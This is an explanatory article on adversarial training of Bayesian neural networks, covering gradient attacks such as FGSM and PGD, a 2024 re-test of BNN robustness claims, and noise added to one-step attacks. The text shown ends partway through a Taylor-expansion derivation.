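# Adversarial training of Bayesian neural networks with randomised attacks

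## What are Bayesian neural networks, adversarial attacks and adversarial training?

Adversarial training of Bayesian neural networks with randomised attacks trains a model so that small, deliberate changes to its inputs do less damage. A Bayesian neural network (BNN) has a probability distribution over its weights, so its predictions average over many weight settings instead of relying on one. An adversarial attack is a small change to an input that makes the network's answer wrong. In adversarial training, a developer attacks the training examples and fits the network to the attacked copies under their correct labels. In the randomised form, the developer draws each attack at random from a distribution, for instance by computing a perturbation from the network's gradient and adding Gaussian noise. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unifying Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*,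 developed a Bayesian theory of this defence and tested it on images and tables of numerical data.

### A distribution over weights

An ordinary classification network turns an input $x$, such as the pixel values of an image, into a probability $p(y \mid x, \theta)$ for each possible label $y$, where $\theta$ is the set of all the network's weights, often millions of numbers. Conventional training looks for the single setting of $\theta$ that makes the training labels most probable. Many other settings usually fit the same data about as well but disagree on unfamiliar inputs, and a network with one fixed setting does not show that disagreement. *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues, 2015) argues for making the weights uncertain, partly because plain networks often misjudge the uncertainty in their training data and so make overly confident decisions.

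The Bayesian treatment starts from a prior, $p(\theta)$, which is a distribution over weights chosen before anyone looks at the data. Arce and colleagues give every weight and bias an independent Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1. The likelihood, $p(\mathcal{D} \mid \theta)$, measures how well a given setting accounts for the training set $\mathcal{D}$; it is the product of the probabilities that the network with weights $\theta$ assigns to the correct training labels. Bayes' rule multiplies the two to give the posterior, the distribution over weights after the training data have been taken into account:

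$$p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}) \propto p(\mathcal{D} \mid \theta)\, p(\theta).$$

To predict the label of a new input, a BNN averages the predictions of all weight settings, each weighted by its posterior probability. In practice a program draws $S$ settings from the posterior and takes the plain mean:

$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D})\, d\theta \;\approx\; \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p(y \mid x, \theta_s).$$

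Suppose three sampled settings give a handwritten digit probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.25 of being a 7. The BNN averages these to get 0.70, a cautious answer because the samples disagree. A conventional network is the extreme case in which the whole posterior is concentrated at a single point, its peak.

Nobody can compute the posterior of a realistic network exactly, because that would require integrating over every possible combination of weights. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which *Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) calls the "gold standard" for BNNs, draws samples that approach the exact posterior as the run gets longer. HMC requires a lot of computation, and *Attacking Bayes* puts its practical limit at a few hundred thousand weights, although *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* (Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues, 2020) used it on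 a network with about 1.8 million.

Variational inference is the cheaper route, and the one that Arce and colleagues take. It replaces the posterior with the best member of a simple family of distributions $q_\psi(\theta)$, where $\psi$ stands for the adjustable parameters of the family. "Best" means closest in Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, which is zero only when the two agree. The divergence from the posterior cannot itself serve as a training objective, since the posterior is the unknown. But for any $q_\psi$ the log-probability of the data splits into two parts,

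$$\log p(\mathcal{D}) = \mathrm{ELBO}(\psi) + \mathrm{KL}\{q_\psi(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D})\},$$

and the left-hand side does not depend on $\psi$. Raising the first part therefore lowers the second by the same amount. That first part, the evidence lower bound or ELBO, contains only things a program can calculate:

$$\mathrm{ELBO}(\psi) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim q_\psi}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(y_i \mid x_i, \theta)\Big] - \mathrm{KL}\{q_\psi(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta)\}.$$

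The expected log-likelihood rewards weight distributions that fit the training labels, and the KL term charges for every departure from the prior.

In mean-field variational inference, $q_\psi$ treats the weights as independent Gaussians, each with its own mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $s_j$. This only doubles the number of quantities to learn, but it cannot represent dependence between weights, such as when two weights could both be larger or both be smaller but not one of each. With the standard Gaussian prior, each weight contributes $\tfrac{1}{2}(\mu_j^2 + s_j^2 - 1) - \log s_j$ to the KL term. The $\mu_j^2$ pulls the mean towards zero, which is why *Bayesian Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) likens the term to weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. The $-\log s_j$ grows without limit as $s_j$ approaches zero, which penalises collapsing the distribution to a point.

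Blundell and colleagues train such a network by sampling, using a procedure called Bayes by Backprop. At each step the program draws a vector of standard Gaussian noise $\xi$ and sets $\theta = \mu + s \circ \xi$, where $\circ$ multiplies entry by entry, which gives an ordinary network with definite weights. It runs a minibatch (a small batch of training examples) through this network and computes the gradient with respect to $\theta$ by backpropagation. This gradient updates the means, and its entrywise product with $\xi$ updates the standard deviations. The KL term adds its own gradient, scaled down so that it counts once per pass through all the minibatches. Then the program draws fresh noise and repeats. Over time, the updates shrink the standard deviations of weights whose random variation harms the predictions, while weights that hardly matter keep a spread close to the prior's.

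### Attacks within a budget

An adversarial example is an input $x' = x + \delta$ that the model misclassifies although it differs only slightly from an input $x$ that the model classifies correctly. "Slightly" needs a number. The attack budget $\varepsilon$ is the largest perturbation allowed to the attacker, and it means little until one states the norm, that is, the way of measuring the size of $\delta$:

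- Under the $L_\infty$ norm, $\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_j |\delta_j| \le \varepsilon$. No single coordinate may change by more than $\varepsilon$, but all of them may change at once.
- Under the $L_2$ norm, $\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_j \delta_j^2} \le \varepsilon$. The limit applies to the total length of the perturbation, and the attacker decides how to spread it.

A budget of the same size can allow very different perturbations under the two norms. For example, images in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, have 28 × 28 pixels, with brightness scaled here to run from 0 to 1. An $L_2$ budget of 2 lets the attacker turn four pixels from black to white, or shift all 784 by about 0.07. An $L_\infty$ budget of 0.25 lets the attacker shift every pixel by 0.25, which gives a perturbation with an $L_2$ length of 7.

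Most attacks use the network's own gradient. Write $\ell_\theta(x, y) = -\log p(y \mid x, \theta)$ for the loss on one example and $g = \nabla_x \ell_\theta(x, y)$ for its gradient with respect to the input, holding the weights fixed. Near $x$ the loss is roughly linear, so a perturbation $\delta$ raises it by about $g \cdot \delta$. A one-step attack picks the $\delta$ within the budget that makes this product largest, and the answer depends on the norm. For the $L_\infty$ norm it is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced:

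$$x' = x + \varepsilon\, \mathrm{sign}(g).$$

Every coordinate moves by the full $\varepsilon$, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. For the $L_2$ norm the best direction is the gradient itself, rescaled to length $\varepsilon$:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\, \frac{g}{\|g\|_2}.$$

Arce and colleagues add noise to this form. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) lists it as the "Fast Gradient $L_2$" method.

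Goodfellow and colleagues also explain why changes too small to notice can do so much harm. If a linear model has $n$ inputs and its weights have average magnitude $m$, the sign attack shifts the output by $\varepsilon m n$. The effect therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though the change to each pixel stays the same size. They argue that neural networks behave linearly enough to have the same weakness, despite their non-linear parts.

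The linear picture becomes less accurate as the perturbation grows, because the gradient at $x$ may point the wrong way a short distance off. Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient at each. In its $L_2$ form it starts at a point $z^0$ inside the budget, often a random one, and repeats

$$z^{t+1} = \Pi\!\left(z^t + \alpha\, \frac{\nabla_z \ell_\theta(z^t, y)}{\|\nabla_z \ell_\theta(z^t, y)\|_2}\right), \qquad t = 0, \dots, T-1.$$

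Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ the projection: if a step ends more than $\varepsilon$ from the original input, $\Pi$ pulls the point straight back to the surface of the allowed ball. The $L_\infty$ version steps along the sign of the gradient and clips each coordinate. (The name says "descent" although the attack climbs the loss; it descends on the negative loss.)

Each sampled setting of a BNN's weights has its own gradient, and a perturbation that fools one setting may not affect the others, so an attacker must also choose how to combine the samples. Carbone and colleagues average the gradients. Feng and colleagues prefer to average the predictions, which gives the BNN's actual prediction, and then differentiate the loss of that average. They note that averaging the gradients makes a weaker attack for the usual convex losses.

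### Training against the worst case

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, state adversarial training as a min-max problem. For a training set of $N$ examples it reads

$$\min_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{N} \; \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \varepsilon} \ell_\theta(x_i + \delta_i,\, y_i).$$

In the inner maximisation, the attacker looks for the allowed perturbation with the highest loss. The trainer then chooses weights that make this loss small, which is the outer minimisation. If the training loss is close to zero at the true inner maximum, no perturbation within the budget can fool the network on those examples. In practice, the program attacks each minibatch using the current weights, replaces the original inputs with the attacked ones and takes a normal training step. It recomputes the attacks each time because a perturbation that worked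 on earlier weights may not work on the current ones. Deterministic adversarial training is this procedure with one computed attack per example, meant to approximate the worst case.

A gradient-based attack such as PGD can only approximate the maximum loss, because the loss of a neural network, as a function of its input, has many local maxima. The attack stops at one of them and doesn't prove that there is no higher one. Mądry and colleagues studied how much this matters by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The end points were far apart but had nearly equal losses, which suggests that a single run of PGD finds a maximum about as high as any other gradient method would. They concede that there may still be isolated, much higher maxima that gradient methods don't find.

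The other obstacle is the amount of computation. Each PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, so each training update takes about 51 of these pairs with 50-step attacks, compared with two with one-step attacks. One-step training avoids most of this computation, but it approximates the maximum loss less accurately and risks catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy under multi-step attacks suddenly collapses.

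A logistic classifier makes a simple example because its inner maximum has an exact solution. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and the model assigns the true label the probability $1/(1 + e^{-m})$, where $m = y(w \cdot x + b)$ is the margin. The model's answer is correct when the margin is positive. If $w = (1.2, 1.6)$, which has $L_2$ norm 2, and $b = 0$, then an input $x = (1.3, 0.9)$ with true label $+1$ has a margin of $1.56 + 1.44 = 3$, and the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.95.

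The loss rises fastest in the direction $-w$, so with an $L_2$ budget of 1, the one-step attack subtracts $w/\|w\|_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$ to give $x' = (0.7, 0.1)$. The new margin is $0.84 + 0.16 = 1$, and the probability of the correct label drops to 0.73. In general the margin falls by $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$, here $1 \times 2$. No other perturbation of the same length can lower it further, so PGD would do no better than the single step. The classifier is still right, and it would take a budget above 1.5 to push the margin below zero and produce an adversarial example. An $L_\infty$ budget of 1 lowers the margin further, by the sum of the absolute weights, 2.8, which leaves only 0.2.

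Adversarial training of this classifier then minimises the average of $\log(1 + e^{-(m - \varepsilon\|w\|_2)})$, which is the ordinary loss with every margin reduced by $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$. Goodfellow and colleagues derive the $L_\infty$ counterpart and point out that, because the reduction is inside the loss, its effect fades once the margins are large, whereas a separate penalty on large weights would keep pushing the weights towards zero.

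### Accuracy and negative log-likelihood

Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under an attack with a stated norm, budget and method. The input in the logistic example above counts as correct for both measures at an $L_2$ budget of 1, but only for clean accuracy at a budget of 2. Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on accuracy against the worst case, because an attack may miss adversarial examples that exist, so a weak attack can make a model seem more robust than it is.

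Neither figure reflects how confident the model was, and the probabilities are a large part of the reason to use a BNN. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) does reflect confidence. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true answer, averaged over the test inputs. A lower NLL is better. An input adds 0.01 to the sum being averaged if the model gave the true label a probability of 0.99, 0.69 if it split its probability evenly between two labels, and 9.2 if it gave the true label 0.0001. Suppose two classifiers each get nine inputs out of ten right, with probability 0.9 on the true label each time. On the tenth, one gives the true label a probability of 0.1 and the other 0.0001. Both have 90% accuracy, but the first has an NLL of 0.33 and the second has an NLL of 1.02.

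## How robust are Bayesian networks without randomised attacks in training?

A well-built attack fools BNNs trained on clean data about as easily as it fools ordinary networks. Several groups had reported that BNNs were harder to fool, and Carbone and colleagues had offered a mathematical explanation. Their explanation still holds in the idealised setting they derived it for, but the experiments that seemed to confirm it used faulty attacks. Training a BNN on deterministic attacks appears to give some protection, though it is unclear whether the random weights contribute to that protection.

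### Why the average gradient might vanish

The argument starts from the data manifold, which is the set of inputs that can occur in practice. For handwritten digits, it is a tiny part of the space of all 784-pixel images, almost all of which look like static. Most small perturbations therefore move a digit image off the manifold, and only those that produce another realistic digit keep it on.

Carbone and colleagues consider a very wide network, trained to convergence on unlimited data. Such a network has zero loss everywhere on the manifold, so the loss cannot change as the input moves along it, and any gradient that remains must point straight off. The training data do not determine how the network behaves there. For any weight setting whose gradient at $x$ is $v$, there is therefore another setting that agrees with it all over the manifold and has the gradient $-v$. Both settings explain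 the training labels equally well. If the prior does not favour either, both get the same posterior probability and their gradients cancel:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D})}\big[\nabla_x \ell_\theta(x, y)\big] = 0.$$

Each sampled network is still vulnerable on its own, but the networks' gradients average to zero, so an attack that follows the average gradient has no direction to move in. This cancellation depends on how the networks differ. Carbone and colleagues do not expect it from bootstrapping, which trains each network on a different resampling of the data, because those networks vary along the data manifold instead of off it.

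The last step needs more than an opposite partner for every weight setting. The settings with gradient $v$ and those with gradient $-v$ must also have equal posterior probability in total. Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, the extended journal version, describe this step of the earlier paper as a conjecture and prove it by another route. They use the fact that a BNN with independent Gaussian priors approaches a Gaussian process as it gets wider. A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions, described by a kernel $K(x, x')$ that gives the covariance between the function's values at two inputs. After training on inputs $x_1, \dots, x_N$, its mean is a weighted sum of kernels,

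$$\bar f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i\, K(x, x_i),$$

where the weights $a_i$ depend on the training data but not on $x$. Suppose now that the manifold is a linear subspace, such as a plane through the origin, and that $v$ is a direction perpendicular to it. If the kernel depends on the dot product, $K(x, x_i) = h(x \cdot x_i)$, the slope of each term in the direction $v$ is

$$v \cdot \nabla_x K(x, x_i) = h'(x \cdot x_i)\,(v \cdot x_i) = 0,$$

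because every training input lies in the subspace and so has $v \cdot x_i = 0$. All the terms are level in the direction $v$, and so is their sum. The kernels of wide networks also depend on the lengths of $x$ and $x_i$, which adds a term proportional to $v \cdot x$, and that is zero too.

The proof holds for a training set of any size, although with little data a gradient along the manifold may remain. It also assumes that the manifold is a linear subspace, which is less plausible for images. Digits, for example, don't form a subspace, because averaging a 3 and a 7 gives two overlaid digits instead of a new one. Bortolussi and colleagues still expect the result to hold approximately, since for many kernels only nearby training points influence a prediction, and a curved manifold is nearly flat over short distances.

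They also checked the effect on an artificial regression problem in which all the data lie on a line in a plane. For BNNs with 512 hidden neurons, trained with HMC, the average slope off the line was between 0.013 and 0.048, depending on how much noise they assumed in the data, compared with 0.123 for the same network with conventional training. Wider networks had smaller slopes under both kinds of training. So the mechanism works where its assumptions hold. But the theorem only covers the gradient at the input itself, and the loss can be flat at $x$ and still rise steeply a short distance away.

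### Random signs against gradient attacks

A finite network will not have an average gradient of exactly zero, and FGSM uses only the sign of each component, so even a minute gradient could guide a successful attack. Carbone and colleagues tested for this by comparing gradient attacks with a random one, which shifts every pixel by $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ with equal probability. They used 500 images, an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.1 and 250 posterior samples for each gradient. One dataset was MNIST and the other was Fashion-MNIST, which has pictures of clothing in the same format. The robust accuracies, in per cent, were:

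| Dataset and inference method | Random signs | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, HMC | 85.0 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| MNIST, variational inference | 95.6 | 93.6 | 93.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, HMC | 81.2 | 84.8 | 82.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST, variational inference | 74.4 | 83.4 | 91.6 |

In three of the four rows, the random signs did more damage than either gradient attack. Carbone and colleagues took this as support for their theorem, reasoning that the average gradient had vanished and so FGSM and PGD had no gradient to follow.

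One would also expect these numbers from gradient masking, where an attack fails because its gradients are uninformative, even though adversarial examples exist. The random perturbations stay within the budget, so an attack close to the worst case would do at least as much damage. For the HMC network on MNIST, the gap between 97.0% and 85.0% means that at least 12% of the images had a perturbation within the budget that fooled the network but that PGD missed. In the last row, PGD also did less damage than FGSM, although PGD takes many steps and FGSM takes only one. A truly flat loss would make gradient attacks about as effective as random ones, but not obviously worse.

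Without any attack, these networks classified about 95% of MNIST test images correctly, and the one trained with variational inference on Fashion-MNIST classified 92% correctly. Accuracy under PGD was close to these figures in three of the four rows, which also suggests that the attack hardly moved the images in a harmful direction.

Carbone and colleagues also trained more than 1,000 networks of different designs and measured how much FGSM changed their predicted probabilities. More accurate networks tended to be less robust if they were conventional, but more robust if they were BNNs trained with HMC. BNNs trained with variational inference did not clearly show this reversal. However, the comparison depends on the same averaged-gradient attack and used a different budget for each of the three training methods.

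### How to attack a network with random weights

An attacker who knows the posterior still doesn't know which weight samples the BNN will draw for its next prediction. The attack therefore has to work on average over the samples, an approach called expectation over transformation. At every step of PGD, the attacker draws several weight samples and combines their gradients.

Using only one sample per step makes the attack noisy, so a defence can look strong merely because the attacker took too few samples. Suppose the gradient for one pixel follows a Gaussian distribution over the posterior, with mean 1 and standard deviation 3. A single sample then has the wrong sign 37% of the time, and a sign-based attack moves the pixel in the direction that helps the network. The mean of 10 samples has the wrong sign 15% of the time, and the mean of 100 samples less than 0.1% of the time.

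It also matters whether the attacker averages the gradients or the predictions. Write $p_s = p(y \mid x, \theta_s)$ for the probability that sample $s$ gives to the true label and $g_s = \nabla_x(-\log p_s)$ for its gradient. The mean of the gradients, $\frac{1}{S}\sum_s g_s$, gives every sample the same weight. The gradient of the mean prediction's loss gives them weights in proportion to $p_s$:

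$$\nabla_x\Big(-\log \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p_s\Big) = \sum_{s=1}^{S} \frac{p_s}{\sum_r p_r}\; g_s.$$

Here the samples that have the most influence are those the attacker has not yet fooled, which still give the true label a high probability.

Suppose three samples of a logistic classifier, with weight vectors of equal length, give the true label probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.01. Their mean is 0.62, so the BNN still classifies the input correctly, and the attacker can only change that by lowering the first two probabilities. The length of $g_s$ is proportional to $1 - p_s$, so the three gradients have relative lengths of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.99. If the gradients are weighted equally, the third makes up 87% of the total length, and the attack mostly targets a network that already misclassifies the input. The weights in the formula above reduce that share to 7%.

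Feng and colleagues, who prefer this second method, also recommend several checks for masked gradients. The attacker should monitor the size of the gradients during the attack, which should never vanish. The attacker should also raise the budget, because if accuracy stays high at a budget large enough to break any classifier, something is wrong with the attack. The attacker can then fix the weights at one or a few posterior samples and attack the resulting ordinary network. Dropout and other random parts should stay on during testing, but normalisation layers should be fixed, because otherwise the prediction for one image can depend on the others in its batch.

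Some systems refuse to classify an input when the BNN is too uncertain about it, so a successful attack on them must produce a wrong answer with low uncertainty. Feng and colleagues designed PGD+ to do this. It first runs 40 steps of PGD to change the BNN's answer, using the BNN's own prediction as the label. It then runs 40 more steps from there to lower the uncertainty, measured by the entropy of the mean prediction, while keeping the total change to the original image within the attack budget. Neither stage requires the true label. In their trials, PGD+ worked better than 80 steps against accuracy alone, and better than attacking a weighted sum of accuracy and uncertainty throughout.

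### The re-test of 2024

Feng and colleagues examined the published code behind several robustness claims, including the experiments by Carbone and colleagues and those in the 2022 preprint of the journal version. They found three problems that reinforced one another.

The attacks averaged the gradients instead of taking the gradient of the mean prediction's loss. The networks' scores before the softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, were also so large that the computation overflowed and the gradient came out as zero for many images. FGSM doesn't move a pixel whose gradient is exactly zero. Finally, the code applied the softmax twice. Standard attack software expects raw scores and applies the softmax itself, but a BNN has to average probabilities, so its output has already been through a softmax. With ten classes, a second softmax turns a probability of 1 into 0.23, so every prediction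 looks uncertain to the attacker.

Feng and colleagues repaired the attack by removing the second softmax, attacking the mean prediction and dividing the scores by 100 while computing the perturbations. They then tested those perturbations on the original, unscaled network. On MNIST, the HMC network's accuracy was 95.9% on clean images, 11.6% under FGSM and 2.2% under 40-step PGD. The network trained with variational inference had an accuracy of 97.4% on clean images, 51.5% under FGSM and 0.1% under PGD.

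These figures are not directly comparable with the 97.0% and 93.8% under PGD that Carbone and colleagues reported, because the re-test used a budget of 0.3 and the original experiment used 0.1. Part of the drop must come from the larger budget. Testing whether BNNs are more robust than other networks requires comparing both at the same budget, which Feng and colleagues did in a second set of experiments.

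They trained new BNNs with four inference methods: HMC, mean-field variational inference, Monte Carlo dropout and function-space variational inference. Monte Carlo dropout switches off random neurons during prediction as well as training and treats the resulting variation as a rough posterior. Function-space variational inference compares the approximation with the prior in terms of the functions the network computes instead of its weights. The attacker used 10 posterior samples at each of 40 PGD steps, and the BNN averaged 100 samples for its prediction. The $L_\infty$ budgets were 0.3 for MNIST, 0.1 for Fashion-MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent for a four-layer convolutional network on the first two datasets and for ResNet-18, a larger standard network, on CIFAR-10.

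| Training method | MNIST: FGSM | MNIST: PGD | Fashion-MNIST: FGSM | Fashion-MNIST: PGD | CIFAR-10: FGSM | CIFAR-10: PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 21.4 | 0.6 | 32.8 | 6.7 | – | – |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 10.2 | 0.5 | 18.5 | 5.4 | 26.5 | 4.2 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 2.6 | 0.6 | 14.0 | 5.5 | 37.2 | 5.3 |
| Function-space variational inference | 41.9 | 0.6 | 23.9 | 5.5 | 43.9 | 5.2 |
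| Conventional training | 37.2 | 1.1 | 34.7 | 8.0 | 24.0 | 4.7 |

Clean accuracy was above 99% on MNIST and between 92% and 95% on the other two datasets. Under PGD, every network scored below the 10% expected from random guessing, and the BNNs had no advantage over the conventional networks. Under FGSM, results varied widely between methods. On CIFAR-10, the FGSM results alone would suggest that Bayesian training nearly doubles robustness, but the difference disappears under PGD, which is a stronger attack.

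At such large budgets almost any undefended network fails, so small advantages might not be visible. Feng and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison over a range of smaller budgets, varying the prior, the learning rate and the length of training. Robust accuracy depended considerably on these choices and on the random seed, but the BNNs still showed no marked advantage. Feng and colleagues also cite a 2021 Oxford thesis by Arno Blaas, which compared an HMC-trained BNN with a conventional network on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and found no difference in robustness.

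Other claims failed for similar reasons. Zhang and colleagues (2021) had proposed a regularisation term to make BNNs more robust, but their code attacked one randomly chosen weight sample instead of the average. It also set the PGD step size to at least 10,000, so each step moved every pixel to the edge of the budget. On MNIST with a budget of 0.16, where Zhang and colleagues had claimed the largest benefit, Feng and colleagues measured 11.4% accuracy under the original PGD attack and 4.2% under the corrected one.

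### What remains of the theory

Feng and colleagues dispute that the experiments show the effect of the infinite-width theorem in real networks, but not the theorem itself. Their results are consistent with the theorem's conditions, because a finite network, an approximate posterior and a curved manifold each leave some gradient for an attacker to follow. An attacker can also start from a random point near the image, where the theorem doesn't guarantee a zero gradient.

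The journal version, accepted on 30 March 2024, does not address the criticism or cite *Attacking Bayes*. Bortolussi and colleagues still attack with the mean of the gradients, now using 50 posterior samples. They replace the random-sign test with a comparison between BNNs and conventionally trained networks, and add the Carlini and Wagner attack, which is also gradient-based. On MNIST with a budget of 0.1, PGD lowered accuracy from 91.4% to 86.4% for the HMC network, from 97.4% to 50.8% for the network trained with variational inference, and from 98.4% to 33.4% for the conventional one. The 2020 paper reported a much higher accuracy for variational inference at the same budget, 93.8%, but the two papers used different networks.

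Bortolussi and colleagues also tried ZOO, an attack that doesn't use the network's gradient. It queries the network at slightly shifted inputs and estimates the gradient from the differences between the outputs. They chose it because earlier work had found it effective against networks whose gradients are hidden. It was much less successful against BNNs than against conventional networks. This is better evidence of robustness than another gradient attack would provide, but it doesn't rule out gradient masking. If the scores are so large that the probabilities round to exactly 0 or 1, a slight shift of the input leaves them unchanged and the estimated gradient is zero too.

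The evidence against inherent robustness also has a gap in the case closest to the theory. Feng and colleagues ran HMC only on a network with about 100,000 weights, trained on 10,000 MNIST images. Their chain was short, with the first 100 samples discarded and the next 100 kept. Someone who believes in the cancellation could object that this is far from the exact posterior of a wide network, and Feng and colleagues leave open whether larger HMC-trained networks are robust. Even so, the gap gives little reassurance to anyone who wants to use a BNN, because the networks that are practical to train are the ones that failed.

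The choice of prior may still have some effect. According to Feng and colleagues, Blaas and Roberts (2021) found that priors keeping the weights small improve robustness by limiting how fast a BNN's output can change with its input. But networks with such priors could not fit the data well, while wider priors improved the fit and reduced robustness. Conventional networks show a similar trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

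### BNNs trained on deterministic attacks

Since a posterior fitted to clean data gives no reliable protection, the obvious next step is to put attacks into the training. Liu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adv-BNN*, combined mean-field variational inference with the min-max training of Mądry and colleagues. In the notation used here, they maximise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \; \min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim q_\psi}\big[\log p(y_i \mid x_i + \delta_i, \theta)\big] \;-\; \mathrm{KL}\{q_\psi(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta)\}.$$

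This is the ELBO with each training input moved to the point within the budget where the expected log-likelihood is lowest. The minimum is inside the sum and outside the expectation, so the attacker must find one perturbation per example that works against the whole distribution of weights.

The program alternates between two stages. In the first, it runs PGD on each example in the minibatch, drawing new weights at every step. In the second, it keeps the attacked examples fixed, draws weights again and updates the means and standard deviations with Bayes by Backprop. This is deterministic adversarial training in the sense used here, because the attack is meant to approximate a single worst case. Liu and colleagues call the attack randomised because the weights change. They also multiply the KL term by a factor between 0 and 1, because the full term can be too strong for small datasets or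 large networks.

They reported a 14% improvement in accuracy over two earlier defences on CIFAR-10, under PGD with an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.035, about 9 of the 255 brightness levels. The two defences were the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues and Random Self-Ensemble, which adds Gaussian noise of a fixed size to the inputs of the network's layers during both training and testing. The gap was larger on a subset of ImageNet, which has larger photographs.

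How much of this gain is real depends on the attack. Liu and colleagues describe PGD for a random network as the ordinary algorithm with newly drawn weights at each iteration, so each step follows a noisy gradient. Random weights may make the mean prediction more stable, and they certainly make the attack harder if the attacker does not average gradients over many draws of the weights. These two effects are hard to tell apart. Roland Zimmermann (2019) tested this in a published comment on Adv-BNN by attacking with expected gradients. Feng and colleagues report that the robustness "significantly diminishes" under his attack, and add that whatever remains may come entirely from the adversarial training rather than the Bayesian part.

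Separating the two would require training a conventional network on equally strong attacks, tuning it as carefully as the BNN, and attacking each network with a method suited to it. The original comparison with Mądry and colleagues' training meets the first requirement but not the last, because its attack takes one weight sample per step, which weakens it against a network with random weights but not against one with fixed weights.

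Later work has not shown a large benefit from making the network Bayesian either. Uchendu and colleagues (2021) trained BNNs directly on adversarial examples from a multi-step attack, and Feng and colleagues describe the robustness gains as small. Doan and colleagues (2022) noticed that Adv-BNN-style training can make the posterior collapse, so that its samples all behave much like a single network. This removes the main reason for having a distribution over weights. To counteract the collapse, Doan and colleagues proposed adding an "information gain" term to the objective.

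Wicker and colleagues (2021) changed the variational objective in another way, to obtain robustness they could certify mathematically. Their code also contained the double softmax and the averaged gradients. Feng and colleagues attribute HMC's robust accuracy of 40% on Fashion-MNIST, with a budget of 0.1, to these errors, and expect about 6% from a correct attack. The errors affect the measured accuracy, but a mathematical certificate doesn't depend on how well an attack performs. However, such certificates usually cover much smaller perturbations than standard tests do.

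The identity behind variational inference, $\log p(\mathcal{D}) = \mathrm{ELBO} + \mathrm{KL}$, requires the same fixed dataset in every term, but Adv-BNN replaces the inputs with attacks that change whenever $q_\psi$ changes. Liu and colleagues point out that their objective is still a lower bound on $\log p(\mathcal{D})$, though a looser one, because the attacker could always choose $\delta_i = 0$ and so the minimum cannot exceed the clean value. But the distribution that maximises a looser bound need not be the one closest to the posterior, and scaling down the KL term removes the guarantee that the objective is a bound at all. Feng and colleagues conclude that Adv-BNN and the method of Doan and colleagues no longer approximate Bayesian inference in the original model. They call for a defence for BNNs that is consistent with Bayesian inference and also protects the uncertainty estimates,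 which the earlier studies had not tested.

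## What does noise added to a one-step attack do to the training signal?

Arce and colleagues keep the defence of a BNN within Bayesian inference by training it on a distribution of attacks. Their simplest distribution adds Gaussian noise to the result of a one-step attack. The gradient step penalises the slope of the loss in its steepest direction, and the noise penalises the curvature in every direction. In conventional networks, a related use of noise prevents catastrophic overfitting, the sudden collapse that makes one-step training unreliable. However, the studies that show this add the noise before computing the gradient, whereas Arce and colleagues add it afterwards.

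### The noisy attack and its expected loss

For weights $\theta$ and a training example $(x, y)$ with input gradient $g$, the attacked input is

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2} + \eta, \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

The program computes the gradient at the clean input, takes a step of length $\varepsilon$ along it, and then adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each pixel. If the gradient is exactly zero, the program adds only the noise. It draws new noise each time it revisits an example, so over many passes the network has to fit a cloud of points around each attacked input instead of a single point.

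The objective that Arce and colleagues optimise averages the log-likelihood over the attack distribution, so training lowers the expected loss over this cloud. A Taylor expansion shows what that involves. Hold the weights fixed, which also fixes the attack direction $\hat g = g/\|g\|_2$, and let $H$ be the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input. To second order,

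$$\ell(x') \approx \ell(x) + g \cdot (\varepsilon \hat g + \eta) + \tfrac{1}{2}(\varepsilon \hat g + \eta)^{\top} H\, (\varepsilon \hat g + \eta).$$

The noise has mean zero, so every term that contains $\eta$ only once averages to zero. Different pixels have independent noise, so the term with two factors of $\eta$ averages to $\sigma^2$ times the sum of the Hessian's diagonal entries, which is its trace:

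$$\mathbb{E}_\eta[\ell(x')] \approx \ell(x) + \varepsilon\|g\|_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon^2\, \hat g^{\top} H \hat g + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2\, \mathrm{tr}\, H.$$

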